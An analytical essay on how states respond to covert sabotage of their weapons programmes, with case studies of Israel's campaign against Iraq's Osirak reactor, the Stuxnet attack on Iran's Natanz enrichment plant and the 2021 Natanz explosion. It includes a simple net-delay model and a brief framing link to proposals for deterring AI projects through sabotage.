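# How targets respond to covert sabotage: hardening, dispersal and acceleration, from Natanz to AI projects

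## What covert sabotage is and how a target can respond

On 11 April 2021, an explosion cut the power to Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and damaged the machines inside. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. Two days later, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, the highest level it had ever acknowledged, and by 16 April it had started (United States Institute of Peace [USIP], 2021).

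Did the sabotage cause that step, or did it give Iran an occasion to do what it would have done anyway? A state that secretly damages a rival's weapons programme hopes to slow it down. If the rival repairs the damage, moves its facilities deeper underground and speeds up its work, the attacker may gain little time or even lose some. The answer has begun to matter for artificial intelligence too, because proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) want states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

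### Three degrees of concealment

Covert sabotage is deliberate damage to a programme, where the attacker hides the damage or does not admit causing it. An open attack, such as an air strike, is one that the attacker admits or makes no effort to disguise. The target is the state or organisation that runs the programme.

Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, define sabotage more broadly, as the "weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within". Friction is their word for the ordinary troubles of any organisation, such as technical faults and workplace disputes, which a saboteur makes worse. Their definition applies whether or not the attacker admits responsibility, so "covert" adds the condition that the attacker does not. Treaty law does not help define sabotage. The Lieber Institute's *Intelligence Wars* notes that the term appears in only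 two articles of the Fourth Geneva Convention, and a standard 1958 commentary found no definition of it anywhere in international law.

In American usage, a covert operation hides the sponsor, while a clandestine one hides the activity itself (DeVine 2022, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*). The difference matters a good deal for how the target responds. A warehouse fire that nobody can trace to a government is covert. If engineers mistake a flaw planted in a batch of parts for a manufacturing defect, the sabotage is also clandestine.

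Sabotage can be concealed to different degrees. It may go undetected, so that the target sees equipment fail but does not know that someone caused it. It may be detected but unattributed, so that the target knows it was sabotage but cannot establish who did it. Or it may be attributed but unacknowledged, so that the target is confident who did it but the culprit denies it or stays silent. One operation can pass through all three stages within days. Janes' *Power failure disrupts Iranian uranium enrichment activity at Natanz, sabotage suspected* recounts that an Iranian spokesman first reported an "accident" after the Natanz explosion. The head of the country's atomic agency was soon speaking of "nuclear terrorism".

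Sabotage that is apparent but officially denied is more common than the popular image of secret operations suggests. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that scholars have long confused whether a sponsor's role is apparent with whether the sponsor acknowledges it. British officials in the 1960s distinguished the two. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove the government's involvement, and "deniable" if decent evidence might exist but ministers could still deny it in Parliament. President Nasser of Egypt knew who was running Britain's secret war against his interests in Yemen, and sent the organisers a Christmas card. Such a denial can suit both sides, since it lets the target's leaders avoid retaliating when public opinion might otherwise force them to.

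### What the target can do

The possible responses run from carrying on to giving up:

- Repair: replacing the damaged equipment and returning to the old plan.
- Hardening: making the programme harder to damage, by burial, guards, vetting of staff or isolated computer networks.
- Dispersal: spreading the work over more sites so that no single attack stops it.
- Going dark: cutting what outsiders can see, by secrecy, hidden sites or the exclusion of inspectors.
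- Acceleration: moving faster, or to a higher level, than the programme would have moved without the sabotage.
- Change of design: switching to another technical route, machine or supplier.
- Slowdown: continuing with less effort or at a lower level.
- Abandonment: stopping.

A target can combine several of these, and usually has reason to. It can bury one plant while it speeds up another.

How a target can respond depends heavily on how much it knows about the sabotage. If it hasn't detected the sabotage, it won't harden its plant against the attacker. It will blame its failures on bad parts or bad engineers, and may redesign a machine that had nothing wrong with it or dismiss the people who understood it best. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) presents a game-theoretic model of this situation, inspired by the Stuxnet malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges.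 In the model, a government bears a continuing cost for its project, such as economic sanctions, and judges from the results how likely the project is to succeed. Hidden sabotage makes the results look worse, and if the apparent chance of success falls far enough, the government drops the project because it no longer justifies the cost.

The effect weakens as the government comes to suspect that its enemy can sabotage it, because it then reads less into its own failures. In the extreme case the attacks gain the attacker nothing, but the attacker has to continue them because a government that expected sabotage and met none would conclude from its good results that it was doing even better than it had thought. Real governments update their beliefs less tidily than the one in the model. Still, the model gives a clear reason to expect a target to slow or abandon its program when sabotage goes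 undetected, and to harden or accelerate it when sabotage is discovered.

A target that knows it has been attacked but cannot identify the attacker is in a more awkward position. Its investigation may find the cause, but Rovner and colleagues describe how it can also set off security measures that breed accusation and paranoia, causing disruption that can rival the original damage. Officials can also misjudge the threat. When a petty criminal began sabotaging British naval dockyards during the American War of Independence, panicked officers were convinced that they faced a much larger and better directed gang. After a 2016 train derailment in India killed about 150 people, ministers hinted at sabotage, but forensic reports ruled out explosives and investigators never filed a charge sheet.

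A target that is confident it knows the culprit can complain in public, retaliate, or use the attack in negotiations. It can also keep quiet, which gives it time to rebuild its defences without alerting the saboteur and a chance to study the saboteur's methods. Historians will have trouble telling a target that kept quiet from one that never noticed the sabotage.

### Why a target might speed up, and why it might not

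A target that discovers how the saboteurs got in learns where it was weak, and it can install something better when it repairs the damage. After the sabotage at Natanz, Iran's foreign minister promised in a letter to the United Nations to replace the damaged centrifuges with more advanced ones.

Sabotage can also change a target's domestic politics. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran's recent nuclear strategy, argues that governments that keep a weapons option open without building a weapon often do so because their elites cannot agree to go further. Sabotage may lead those elites to agree. Disney (2012), in *Our Own Worst Enemy*, warned that sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations risked producing a consensus in Tehran for a more provocative stance, possibly including a bomb. His warning was a forecast, and it is easy to make a similar one about any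 pressure on any government.

A target that is already in talks can also use sabotage as an occasion to bargain, by making a conspicuous advance and offering to reverse it in exchange for concessions. Iran did this in April 2021, when it made ending its "remedial measures" conditional on the lifting of American sanctions. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* summarises the political scientist Tristan Volpe's argument that a state's leverage is greatest around the point where it can produce the explosive material for a bomb. A state with little capability cannot make its threat to build a bomb believable, and a state very close to a bomb cannot make its promise to refrain believable. Advancing past the point of greatest leverage may therefore weaken a government's bargaining position.

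Acceleration, however, takes money, trained people and parts. Saboteurs often target parts because a young programme depends on a few foreign suppliers. Rovner and colleagues think that a committed state can find other suppliers and recover from such setbacks, but recovering is easier than going faster than before. A programme already working at full capacity cannot speed up. The programmes best placed to accelerate are those whose governments had been holding them back, for diplomatic reasons or because they had not reached a decision, since they can speed up once those limits are lifted.

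A government that has suffered covert sabotage may also slow its programme for fear that rushing would provoke air strikes. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Iran halted its dedicated weapons programme in 2003 because of international pressure and the risk of military attack, and then concentrated on enrichment, which it could defend as civilian.

### Uranium enrichment, and what inspectors see

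Much of the evidence about acceleration concerns uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle a little richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas so little, a plant connects many of them in cascades, in which each stage passes its enriched gas forward and its depleted gas, the tails, back.

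Four levels of uranium enrichment recur in the Iranian case. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the world powers capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, a level suited to power reactors. International accounting rules classify uranium as highly enriched from 20 percent, a level research reactors can use. Iran began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent.

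Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is done while the percentage is still low. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That ratio falls to 26 at 3.67 percent enrichment, four at 20 percent, two-thirds at 60 percent and one-ninth at 90 percent. *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?* (2021), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes Iran's cascades as probably arranged in three steps, up to 20 percent, from 20 to 60 and from 60 to 90, with the last step very short.

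Sources disagree about whether uranium enriched to 60 percent can be used in a weapon. SIPRI said in 2021 that it could not make a useful nuclear explosive, whereas *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* says Iran could have used the material directly in a crude device. The words "useful" and "crude" may explain most of the disagreement. Either way, a country with a stock of 60 percent uranium has little enrichment left to do.

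Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material at a state's declared sites, check which machines are running, and take environmental samples by wiping traces of material from surfaces. Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, quotes an IAEA report that samples from Natanz dated 22 April 2021 showed enrichment levels of up to 63 percent, which the agency found consistent with the fluctuations Iran had described. Inspectors could therefore check Iran's claim against their own evidence. They see far less of undeclared sites, centrifuge workshops, or work on the weapon itself.

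The historical record therefore covers visible responses better than hidden ones. Raising the enrichment level at a declared plant is about the best-documented response a target can make, and also the one a government would pick if it wanted foreigners to notice. A hidden workshop may not be discovered until years later, if at all.

### Net delay

Whether attacks on nuclear programmes delay them at all is disputed. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), a study of the bombing of nuclear facilities, contrasts many policymakers' confidence in force with a scholarly literature that regards it as ineffective. The question is hard to settle partly because people count the damage and overlook the target's response. Net delay is how much later a programme reaches its goal once both are included.

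Suppose that a programme has T months of work left when the saboteurs strike, and that they destroy d months' worth. The remaining work is now T + d. Suppose also that the target raises its pace by a fraction g, and that its new guards, checks and isolated networks use up a fraction h of that pace, the security cost. Dividing the work by the pace gives the new time to completion:

new time = (T + d) / ((1 + g)(1 − h))

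net delay = new time − T

Suppose a programme is 24 months from its goal (T = 24) and sabotage sets it back three months (d = 3). If protection doesn't slow the work, the programme can still finish on time by working 12.5 percent faster, since 27 divided by 1.125 is 24. If protection slows the work by a tenth, it needs a 25 percent speed-up to offset both the damage and the slowdown. A programme six months from its goal would have to work 50 percent faster to make up the same damage, even if protection didn't slow it at all.

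| Months of work left (T) | Security cost (h) | Net delay with no speed-up | Speed-up (g) that cancels the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 3 months | 12.5% |
| 24 | 0.1 | 6 months | 25% |
| 6 | 0 | 3 months | 50% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 4 months | 67% |

*Three months of damage (d = 3) in every row.*

Security measures that slow the work by a tenth double the delay in the second row, because they slow the target in every remaining month, while the damage sets it back only once. A 24-month programme that loses a tenth of its pace finishes about 2.7 months late even if the saboteurs break nothing, so an attacker can delay a target nearly as much by frightening it into adding security as by damaging it.

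Hardening can save time if the target would otherwise be attacked again. Three attacks that each cause a three-month delay would stretch a 24-month project to 33 months. If the target hardens after the first attack and this prevents the other two, it finishes in about 30 months, even though hardening slows its work by a tenth.

The formula assumes that g is constant, though a burst of effort may fade, and that the target's goal does not change. If a government wanted only reactor fuel but decides after an attack that it wants a bomb, it had no T for the bomb before the attack, so the formula cannot express what the sabotage did. The value of g should also exclude any speed-up the target had already scheduled, which is very hard to do in practice.

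### Telling a response from a coincidence

The effect of sabotage is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same programme would have gone without it. Rovner and colleagues note that Iran's total output of enriched uranium rose during the period of the Stuxnet attacks. That could mean that the attacks failed, that Iran worked harder because of them, or that output would otherwise have risen more. Delays are just as ambiguous, because a programme's own managers may have caused them. After Iran had begun to accumulate uranium enriched to 20 percent, Hymans observed in *Foreign Affairs* that the country had taken 25 years to get that far and might never finish, whatever outsiders did.

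Timing also biases the evidence, because saboteurs tend to strike when a programme is about to achieve something. An advance soon after an attack is therefore to be expected even if the attack had no effect on the target's plans. Research on these issues has hardly begun. Rovner and colleagues end their article by listing open questions, including how victims of sabotage have reacted and whether they adapted.

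What remains is to put the same four questions to each case.

Whether sabotage caused a target to take a step depends partly on whether the target had already planned it. Laws, budgets, equipment orders and half-dug tunnels are good evidence of such plans when they date from before there was any sabotage to respond to. If they show that the step was already on its way, sabotage can have changed at most its date or size.

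The time between the sabotage and the target's next step helps show whether one caused the other. If years pass, the step may have other explanations. A target that acts within days must already have been able to take the step, since nobody designs and builds a centrifuge cascade in a week, but the sabotage may still have settled the decision.

A target's public claim that sabotage provoked an advance is weak evidence that it did, because governments like to blame others for their advances and such a claim is easy to make. Internal records, captured documents and scientists' later testimony deserve more weight, especially when the witness would have preferred a different story.

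Other changes at the time, such as new sanctions, a war, an election, a new supplier or a round of talks, may explain an advance as well as sabotage does. The Natanz explosion came one week into indirect negotiations between Iran and the United States over the nuclear deal, when Iran had a motive to raise its enrichment level even without the attack on its power supply.

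## Iraq's nuclear programme, 1979 to 1991

Israel attacked Iraq's nuclear programme covertly in 1979 and 1980, then openly in June 1981. Iraq carried on with the same reactor after the covert attacks, but set up a secret weapons programme after the open one. Outsiders uncovered that programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The case can be used to compare covert and open attacks on the same target, although much else had changed for Iraq by 1981, mainly because it had gone to war with Iran.

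### A reactor from France

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. Around the end of 1974 it began asking France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes a lot of plutonium. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons, and once separated from the spent fuel it can be used in a bomb, as highly enriched uranium can. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, writes that this reactor would have yielded enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year.

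France refused, and in 1975 agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, a much poorer source of plutonium, along with a smaller reactor. The larger one became known as Osirak. That September Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". France also promised fuel enriched to 93 percent, so Iraq might either use the fuel itself in a bomb or use the reactor to make plutonium.

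Israeli protests in Paris achieved little. According to *Operation Opera*, Israel Defense's account of the intelligence work, Mossad officers, military analysts and atomic scientists formed a group called New Era to keep Iraq from getting the reactor.

### Sabotage, killings and threats

At about three in the morning on 6 April 1979, explosions wrecked a hangar at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, where the shipbuilder CNIM had the reactor vessels ready to ship to Iraq. According to JTA's *No clue as to identity of saboteurs of French nuclear plant*, French police thought the intruders knew both explosives and nuclear equipment and had probably used ordinary keys. Environmental groups claimed responsibility, but a police source quoted in The Press' *'Foreign agents' blew up N-gear* (1979) did not take them seriously. French newspapers hinted that Israel was responsible, while officials said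 they had no leads. Most people attribute the operation to Israel, which has never plainly admitted it.

Sources disagree on how long the sabotage delayed the reactor. JTA reported within days that rebuilding would take two years, and TIME's *Attack* stated in 1981 that delivery had slipped by two years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* puts the delay at six months. Details from the local historian Daniel Blech in *Silences et tabous* (2020), by Gomez-Estienne, Viollet-Repetto and colleagues, favour the shorter figure. CNIM's director told staff representatives to expect 30,000 hours of repair work and to allow six to twelve months for materials. Iraq asked for new vessels, but France's prime minister, Raymond Barre, offered repaired ones with a seven-year guarantee, and they left in October 1979. TIME seems to have repeated the early two-year forecast as fact.

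Even six months may overstate the effect on the reactor, because French firms were still building the reactor hall. In early 1980 Israeli eavesdroppers intercepted a telegram about a welding machine that workers had mislaid inside it. Israel Defense adds that Israeli intelligence tried to prolong the delay by sending messages to Saddam, and that the Iraqis hesitated before accepting the French offer, though they cannot have hesitated for long.

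In 1980 the campaign began to target people. On 14 June, in a Paris hotel, someone killed Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian scientist with a senior post in the Iraqi programme. Three months later Abd al-Rahman Rasoul, an Iraqi nuclear official, died in Paris, apparently of poison. Blech recounts bombings at an engineering firm that worked on the reactor and at the flat of a bookseller who shared a name with one of its project directors. In August employees of the French contractors received letters threatening to kill them unless they left Iraq, and some went home. On 22 September the French foreign ministry summoned the Israeli ambassador and told him indirectly that the letters should stop.

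Israel Defense credits the letters with halting work at the site for several months. But Iraq invaded Iran that same day, and about a week later Iranian Phantom jets bombed the reactor site, slightly damaging the dome. JTA's *France to renew work on nuclear reactor in Iraq* attributes the interruption to the air raid, after which France evacuated its technicians overland. France agreed to resume work after repeated Iraqi requests. Because the threats and the raid came only weeks apart, it is impossible to say how much of the pause the covert campaign caused.

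France kept supplying Iraq, but on tighter terms. In 1980 it shipped about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Blech describes as one of six promised loads, and it irradiated the fuel beforehand to make it harder to handle. Blech credits Israeli diplomacy, with American support, for both restrictions. France had also been developing a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only about 7 percent, too little for a bomb, but Iraq had turned it down. After the explosion, two French magazines suggested that the French government was quietly relieved. Pressure on the supplier worked at least in part, though diplomats rather than saboteurs seem to have applied most of it.

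Iraq repaired the damage, and by early 1980 it had strengthened the defences around Tuwaitha, the research centre near Baghdad where the reactor stood. The New Era group had concluded that no covert operation could stop the project. Israeli commanders then rejected a commando raid for fear that their men would get caught in those defences, which left bombing as the remaining option. Hardening may therefore have helped move Israel from covert to open attack, though Israel Defense does not establish that Iraq added the defences because of La Seyne. French technicians later described high walls, heavy weapons and constant surveillance at the site, but they dated the change to the war with Iran.

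There is one sign that Iraq also accelerated its programme. Reiter, following the Iraqi physicist Khidhir Hamza, writes that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon in defiance of the treaty. This was eight months after the explosion, but Reiter connects the order with the Iranian revolution earlier that year. Saddam's treatment of Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, suggests that he was not in a hurry to get a bomb. He imprisoned Jafar in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition and kept him in detention until after the air strike.

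### The air strike and the secret programme

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the Osirak reactor in under two minutes, before it began operating. The bombs killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel's military intelligence wanted to say the aircraft were Iranian, which would have made the strike another deniable operation. Prime Minister Menachem Begin, who later asked "What are we, thieves in the night?", overruled it and announced the strike the next day.

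Saddam released Jafar and put him to work on a bomb. Reiter dates his return to September 1981. The physicist Richard Wilson, who visited the ruins in 1982, dates the release and the order to early July in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*. Saddam told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression without a deterrent. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in a 2010 article quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ distorts Osirak strike outcome to justify pre-emptive strike against Iran's*, writes that Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget dedicated to nuclear weapons before the strike. By September it had all three, along with a clear mandate from Saddam.

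The programme grew enormously after the strike. Reiter gives figures of 400 scientists and $400 million before it, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis extract published by History News Network, also gives the $10 billion and reports Hamza's claim that the programme had 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years. These numbers need caution. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, called Hamza a "professional liar", and the former weapons inspector David Albright, who had written an article with Hamza, concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate. Even if the totals are right, they cover most of a decade and do not show how much Iraq spent in the first years after the strike.

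With the reactor gone, Iraqi scientists turned mainly to enriching uranium. According to Fields (2025), *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Saddam told them to pursue several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project had. One was electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, where the lighter ions curve more tightly. Iraqi chemists told IAEA inspectors that they had also worked on a process to supply those machines with slightly enriched uranium. Iraq later concentrated on gas centrifuges and bought the technology in West Germany.

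Iraq kept seeking a reactor at first. It asked France to rebuild Osirak, and after those talks broke down it began Project 182, a plan to build a heavy-water reactor at home. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) dates the start to 1984 or 1985 and describes the project as still on paper in mid-1988. Reiter reports that Iraq essentially dropped it that year because enrichment was competing for the same resources. The Duelfer Report, the American inquiry into Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, also places the shift to more clandestine enrichment in the mid-1980s. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes its finding that the loss of the reactor and Iraq's failure to replace it forced that shift.

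Iraq chose to hide its nuclear programme. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, telling him, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then confirm that Israel had destroyed Osirak, which encouraged foreigners to think that Iraq's nuclear ambitions had ended. Iraq also asked the KGB for advice. Soviet officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise industrial plants, hide their heat from reconnaissance and build walls that would blow outwards, so that the frame would survive a bomb and workers could rebuild quickly.

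The concealment worked for ten years. Before the 1991 inspections, the press had speculated about clandestine work, but the IAEA had no hard information. After losing the Gulf War, Iraq tried to hide the whole programme again. According to FAS, workers stripped electromagnetic equipment out of two sites, guards turned inspectors away from the places where it had gone, and officials denied that the Al Atheer plant had anything to do with weapons.

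In August 1990, Iraq was still some years from a bomb. It had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000 centrifuges. Jafar expected the plant to be ready in 1993 or 1994, and Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Its scientists also had not fully solved the problems of weapon design, such as shaping the explosives that squeeze the core. Iraq's clearest acceleration came after its own invasion of Kuwait that month, when it started what would have become a crash programme, according to a 1995 IAEA report.

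### Whether the strike delayed a bomb

Scholars agree that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 but disagree over whether it would have had one without the strike. The conventional view is that the bombing delayed the programme. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the American National Security Council staff, argued that the delay was just long enough for the Gulf War and the inspections afterwards to stop Saddam for good. Reiter names Jeremy Tamsett as the ablest defender of this view. Tamsett's best evidence is that the strike pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where parts shortages and engineering problems hampered it for a decade. Tamsett added that without the strike, Iraq could have spent the enrichment money on secret plutonium reactors.

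Reiter replies that Osirak would not have produced a bomb anyway. His case turns on how much plutonium the reactor could make, and the estimates range widely:

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq, late 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | about 10 weeks |

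*Five kilograms is Reiter's figure for the most sophisticated small bomb. The times are simple division and assume that nobody interferes.*

Shortly after the strike, the US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years per warhead, even if it evaded every inspection. Evasion would have been hard. Reiter calculates that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods some 1,200 times, in a building where French technicians worked every day and the IAEA would probably have installed cameras. The extra fuel consumption would have alerted France, which could have stopped deliveries. He also thinks that unsolved problems of weapon design would have delayed a plutonium bomb as surely as a uranium one.

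The weak point in this argument is its assumption that inspectors would detect cheating. Iraq barred inspectors for months from September 1980, saying the war made the site unsafe, although the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. In 1991 Australia's delegate to the IAEA said that inspectors had found undeclared production and separation of plutonium in facilities under safeguards, so Iraq had evidently cheated in buildings that inspectors visited. Still, hiding an experiment is much easier than hiding 1,200 rod movements. Hamza, who had once argued that the Iraqis could evade the cameras, conceded in 2003 that it was difficult to cheat with that reactor.

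In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on several new Iraqi sources and reached a conclusion between those of the two camps. She finds that the strike triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder, slower technical route. Jafar estimated that the programme would take some twelve or thirteen years to complete. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years after the strike. One can still argue that the strike delayed Iraq by assuming that it would otherwise have started a serious programme in, say, 1983, but that date is speculative.

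### Did the strike cause the secret programme?

Iraq's earlier plans support parts of every account. Iraq had thought about nuclear weapons since 1971, Saddam had boasted of an Arab bomb in 1975, and by late 1979 somebody had calculated how much plutonium Osirak could make. The strike therefore cannot have created the wish for a bomb, but there is no earlier record of an institution set up to build one. Fields quotes Braut-Hegghammer's judgment that the effort before the attack was "both directionless and disorganized". This counts against the view that bombing the reactor stopped an advanced weapons project, and it fits Reiter's account that the reactor would not have led to a bomb.

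The timing supports Braut-Hegghammer on the decision but is weaker evidence about the programme's speed. Saddam gave his order within one to three months of the strike. He could act that quickly because the order required only a released prisoner and a budget. By Fields's account, the enrichment work then progressed fitfully until 1987. Tamsett points to Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991, ten years after the strike. By then Iraq had also fought an eight-year war and mismanaged its programme, which could explain the failure just as well.

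Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005) reports that Jafar's memoir dates Iraq's quest for nuclear weapons to the Israeli bombing. Another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadduri, makes the same claim, though Reiter thinks he overstates it. Both men have a reason to describe their work before 1981 as innocent. Much of the testimony for an earlier weapons effort comes from Hamza, whose credibility is poor for other reasons. American intelligence analysts had no personal stake in when the weapons effort began. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) reports that in August 1981 the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have done more harm than good. This was a forecast, but the analysts foresaw Iraq's long evasion of inspectors before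 anyone outside the country knew of it.

The strike's effect on delay is the hardest to separate from other events. François Mitterrand became president of France in May 1981, a few weeks before the strike, and he was friendlier to Israel and stricter about nuclear exports than his predecessors. By December his government had decided to supply only Caramel fuel to any rebuilt reactor. Reiter finds no solid evidence that the strike prompted this decision. If France would have insisted on Caramel anyway, Osirak would soon have become less useful for making a bomb even without the strike.

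### Two attacks, two responses

| | After the covert attacks of 1979 and 1980 | After the open strike of 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor | France repaired the vessels and delivered them | France declined to rebuild |
| Protection | Iraq added defences at the known site | Iraq disguised and dispersed new plants |
| Inspectors | Still had access, apart from the wartime gap | Saw the ruins but not the new programme |
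| Weapons organisation | None with its own staff or budget | A separate one by September 1981 |
| Technical route | A French reactor | Mainly uranium enrichment |

Iraq's case may not show that covert sabotage provokes less than bombing does, partly because the two attacks did different amounts of damage. After the sabotage at La Seyne, Iraq could still get its reactor, so it had good reason not to alarm its supplier, France, with a secret weapons programme. After the bombing in June 1981, it had much less to lose. This difference explains Iraq's later concentration on enrichment better than it explains Saddam's original order, since he gave the order before France had turned him down.

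The sabotage also happened in France, to equipment that French insurers paid for, while the air strike hit a site just outside Baghdad and Begin boasted of it. Saddam could treat the explosion at La Seyne as his contractor's problem. No one knows whether an equally destructive but unclaimed explosion at Tuwaitha would have affected him as much as the air strike did.

Before the June 1981 strike, the programme had already been through the explosion at La Seyne, the death of el-Meshad, the threatening letters and the Iranian air raid. The Iraqis learned something from each about the weakness of a single, famous, foreign-built reactor. Saddam's order may have been a response to the whole series, with the strike as the final trigger, in which case the covert attacks were partly responsible for what followed.

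The effect of the war with Iran is the hardest to separate from that of the Israeli strike. The Independent gives both as reasons why Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms ended and its programme went underground. Iran had bombed the reactor site in 1980, and it was a larger country that Iraq had failed to defeat quickly, so Saddam had reason to want a bomb, and to hide the plants that would make one, even without the Israeli strike. The war also left him less money for those plants. Yet his reported words to Jafar in the summer of the strike were about Israel.

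## Stuxnet and Iran's enrichment, 2009 to 2013

Unlike Iraq's leaders, who knew each time their programme was attacked, the engineers at Natanz may have spent a year watching centrifuges break without knowing why. Stuxnet was malicious software that took over the industrial controllers setting the centrifuges' speed, pushed the machines outside their safe range and switched off the warnings that would have alerted operators. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, describes it as part of a larger American and Israeli effort to sabotage Iran's nuclear sites. Neither government confirmed this at the time.

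The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so Iran had already taken one standard hardening measure, network isolation, before the attack. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reasoned that Stuxnet must have arrived on a removable drive, which a member of staff may have carried in unknowingly.

### Failures without a known cause

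Natanz used the IR-1, an old centrifuge design that breaks often. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, that about a tenth of the machines could fail in a normal year. Iran installed them in cascades of 164, with 18 cascades to a unit.

The IAEA (2009) found 4,920 centrifuges enriching uranium on 31 May 2009. By 29 January 2010 the number had fallen to 3,772, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010). The losses were concentrated in a single unit, A26. Twelve of its cascades were enriching in June 2009, but only six were in November. By the end of January, Iran had disconnected machines in 11 of the others.

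Albright and colleagues estimated from these reports that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges within a few months. Ordinary breakage among the 8,692 machines installed at the peak would have been about 870 in a whole year. Repairs were also slow, and six of the unit's cascades were still out of action in August 2010.

Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for this. The speeds written into the software matched the normal speed of the IR-1 and the speed at which its rotor would fly apart. But they could not confirm that Natanz used the electrical equipment the software looked for, and the IAEA did not know either. They also noted that badly made parts might have caused the same failures, though it would then be odd that the machines had run for months first.

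While the machines were failing, Iran kept installing new ones in another unit. On 7 February 2010 it informed the IAEA that it would start enriching to 20 percent. It began two days later with one cascade in the pilot plant at Natanz, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor. Stuxnet was not yet publicly known, so the sabotage could have prompted this step only if Iran had already discovered it and kept quiet, which is possible. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic agency, later dated the attack to mid-2009 but did not say when his staff had found it.

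Iran was also willing to bargain during these months. Turkey and Brazil mediated a deal in 2010 in which Iran agreed to send low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. The Cato Institute finds no sign that the broken centrifuges contributed to Iran's decision.

### Discovery

On 12 July 2010 Sergey Ulasen, who worked for the antivirus company VirusBlokAda, described Stuxnet on a security forum. *Stuxnet And Its Hidden Lessons On the Ethics Of Cyberweapons* (Singer, 2015) recounts how a German team led by Ralph Langner worked out that its target was Natanz.

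That November the whole plant stopped enriching. Inspectors counted 29 cascades enriching on 5 November and none on 16 November, according to an IAEA report attached to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010). Iran told the agency on 22 November that 28 were running again, but gave no reason for the stoppage. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked at once whether Stuxnet had caused it. A month later, Albright and colleagues suggested that Iran might instead have shut the plant down to remove the malware.

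Salehi confirmed on 23 November that a virus had reached Iran's nuclear sites, but claimed that vigilant staff had stopped it from doing harm. Within a week President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems "for a limited number of our centrifuges". Both men had a motive to play down the damage, so Ahmadinejad's admission is more credible than Salehi's denial.

### What the inspectors counted

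Iran's output of enriched uranium rose over these years. Jones (2011), in *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, calculated monthly output from the differences between successive IAEA totals. It was about 55 kilograms in 2009 and rose to about 80 from late November, although the number of working cascades had dropped from 30 to 23 or 24. Output per machine had risen by about 75 percent. From August to October 2010, Iran made 91 kilograms a month, about 65 percent more than in 2009.

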